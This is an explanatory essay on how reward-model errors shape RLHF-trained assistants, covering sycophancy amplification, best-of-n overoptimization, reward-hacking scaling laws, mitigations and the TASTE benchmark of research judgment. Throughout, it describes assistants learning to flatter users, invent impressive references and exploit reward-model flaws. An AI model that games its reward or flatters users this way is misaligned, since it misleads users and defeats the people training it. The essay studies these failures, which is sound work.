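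Suppose an assistant flatters the user half the time, and raters prefer the flattering answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. The flattering answer then scores only 0.20 higher. With λ at 0.1, the trained assistant flatters 88% of the time, and with λ at 0.05, 98% of the time. Similarly, lowering the chess networks' temperature turned a majority's mistake into a near certainty.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, in general, the direction of the change depends on which answer raters favor when only one agrees with the user. If they favor the agreeing answer on average, the reward will be higher for that answer too, and training amplifies the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result for length, where training dramatically amplified a slight skew in the raters' choices.

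### Searching for the model's mistakes

Goldberg tested his models on clinic patients who hadn't been selected for high scores, so a model's errors affected the results only as often as they happened to arise. Training an assistant, by contrast, searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, which can include answers it overrates.

If the corn judges' formula gave too much weight to length, it would misrank some ears in a set of 500. But a farmer who bred corn for the formula's score, year after year, would end up with very long ears and perhaps no higher yield.

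The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and the values and errors both follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs of answers correctly, about as well as the better model in *DualEval* predicted people's choices.

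| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

In the second and third columns, half of the winner's score is always error, because value and error contribute equally to high scores. The score therefore exaggerates the improvement. The answers still get better with more search, but by less each time. The first tenfold increase adds 1.09 and the fourth adds 0.43.

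The last column adds a rare flaw. One answer in 1,000 has some feature, say an impressive reference that the assistant made up, which earns it a score of 10 although its true value is −2. Ten answers will rarely include one, but a thousand will include at least one 63% of the time, and it always wins. The winning answer's true value peaks at about 70 answers and then falls, while its score keeps rising.

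An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this flaw, because only about two of 1,000 random pairs would contain an answer that exploits it. The reward model would still get close to 75% of the pairs right.

More search helps as long as higher-scoring answers are, on average, better. It starts to do harm when it reaches scores so high that they come mostly from errors. This never happens if the errors follow a bell curve, but it can happen quite early if there are rare large errors.

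*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies this for problems with checkable answers. The effect of drawing more samples depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among the very highest scores. Accuracy can keep improving if correct answers are more common there, even when extreme scores are fairly common, but it peaks at a finite number of samples if incorrect answers are.

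### Measuring the decline

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, and then optimised against those. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score at first rose in proportion to √K, then fell past a certain point.

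Best-of-n sampling shows where the square root comes from. For large n, K is about log n − 1, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to √K until the reward model's large errors dominate.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. That seems too sweeping, since *Tail Competition* gives conditions under which more samples keep helping. It's still sensible to expect the rise and fall when nobody knows what the reward model's largest errors look like.

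Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons. The reason is that comparisons say nothing about answers that nobody compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Noisy choices change the constants in their proof but not the form of the law.

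They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made as many as 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Extra data increases the achievable gain only slowly, because the gain depends on log M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8 and the achievable gain by about 22%. The same relationship suggests that K should grow with log M, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify optimising the assistant only about 50% further from its original version.

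These experiments isolate the reward model's own error. The gold model is right by definition, so if it scored long answers higher, longer answers would count as better. With real raters, b(x) is also an error. Answers could therefore start getting worse by the standard people would endorse on reflection while still getting better by the raters' quick judgments.

### What reduces the damage

Limiting K is the standard precaution. It reduces the harm from both kinds of error, but it also limits real improvement.

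Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods reduced the damage. In the best-of-n example, suppose a second reward model had an equally rare but unrelated flaw. If the assistant used the lower of the two scores, only one answer in a million would still be overrated. But reward models trained on the same raters' judgments will all reproduce the raters' preference for flattery, so comparing the models won't reveal it.

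Retraining on new feedback targets the errors the search has found. People rate the assistant's current answers, including those that exploit a flaw, and the next reward model learns to score such exploits lower. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeating this slows the decline, but each round gains less than the one before. Retraining also works only if the raters notice the flaw, and a rater who doesn't check references will reward invented ones again.

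Developers can also correct a known bias directly. *One Bias After Another* builds probes for length, uncertainty and position (whether an answer comes first or second) and uses them to adjust the rewards. It developed the length correction on only one set of school mathematics problems, so the correction may not work as well on other kinds of question.

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing one bias can shift training towards others. If longer answers no longer score higher, the assistant may learn to give flattering or confident ones that still do. The paper considers these two biases the most likely to replace length.

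A correction can also remove a preference that raters were right to have. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two ways of reducing the effect of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. Some of those questions probably needed a long answer. As with the drinking penalty in kidney allocation, quick choices alone don't show how much of a preference people would keep on reflection. A modest number of considered choices could show this, just as adjudicated grades exposed the errors in quick grades of eye photographs.

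### Choosing between research proposals

Considered choices are harder to collect when experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The models were general-purpose, not reward models fitted to these researchers, so the test measured how well a language model can stand in for an expert judge without being trained to.

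Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests would miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair.

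| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues say that discussion combined with strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise it. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but there were only 76 and 65 comparisons, so that rise could easily be chance. The clearest difference in agreement is between confident and unconfident judgments after discussion.

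Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both, but more reflection might not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

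For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would match these choices 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched 60% of them, and the other models were close to chance.

This comparison favours the researchers because, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion of *TASTE*, they had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

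Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 choices between proposals written for different questions. If the overall figure of 60% was calculated in the same way, it matched only about four of the 18 choices between proposals for the same question. That is worse than guessing, so the model must have been following a rule that the researchers did not use. The researchers had instructions not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, but the models gave it a lot of weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

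Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The models' poor results may be partly due to how the proposals were selected. Before the researchers saw any proposals, Opus 4.6 graded a larger set and discarded the weaker ones through several rounds of best-of-n selection. The remaining proposals would have differed less in the qualities that Opus 4.6 could recognise, and probably in those that similar models could recognise too. Selection likewise made the Oregon admissions committee look worse than it was. Researchers could test this explanation by having people and models compare proposals drawn at random from the full set before selection.

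Examples of the researchers' earlier choices helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher preferred. Such shortcuts may predict a few more choices, but an AI system trained to score well with such a model could propose the researcher's favourite technique every time.

Other tests of research judgment that Baig and colleagues mention use citation counts or experimental results as the standard. *TASTE* uses researchers' preferences, so it marks a model wrong for disagreeing with a researcher about a proposal, even if the research would have proved the model right.
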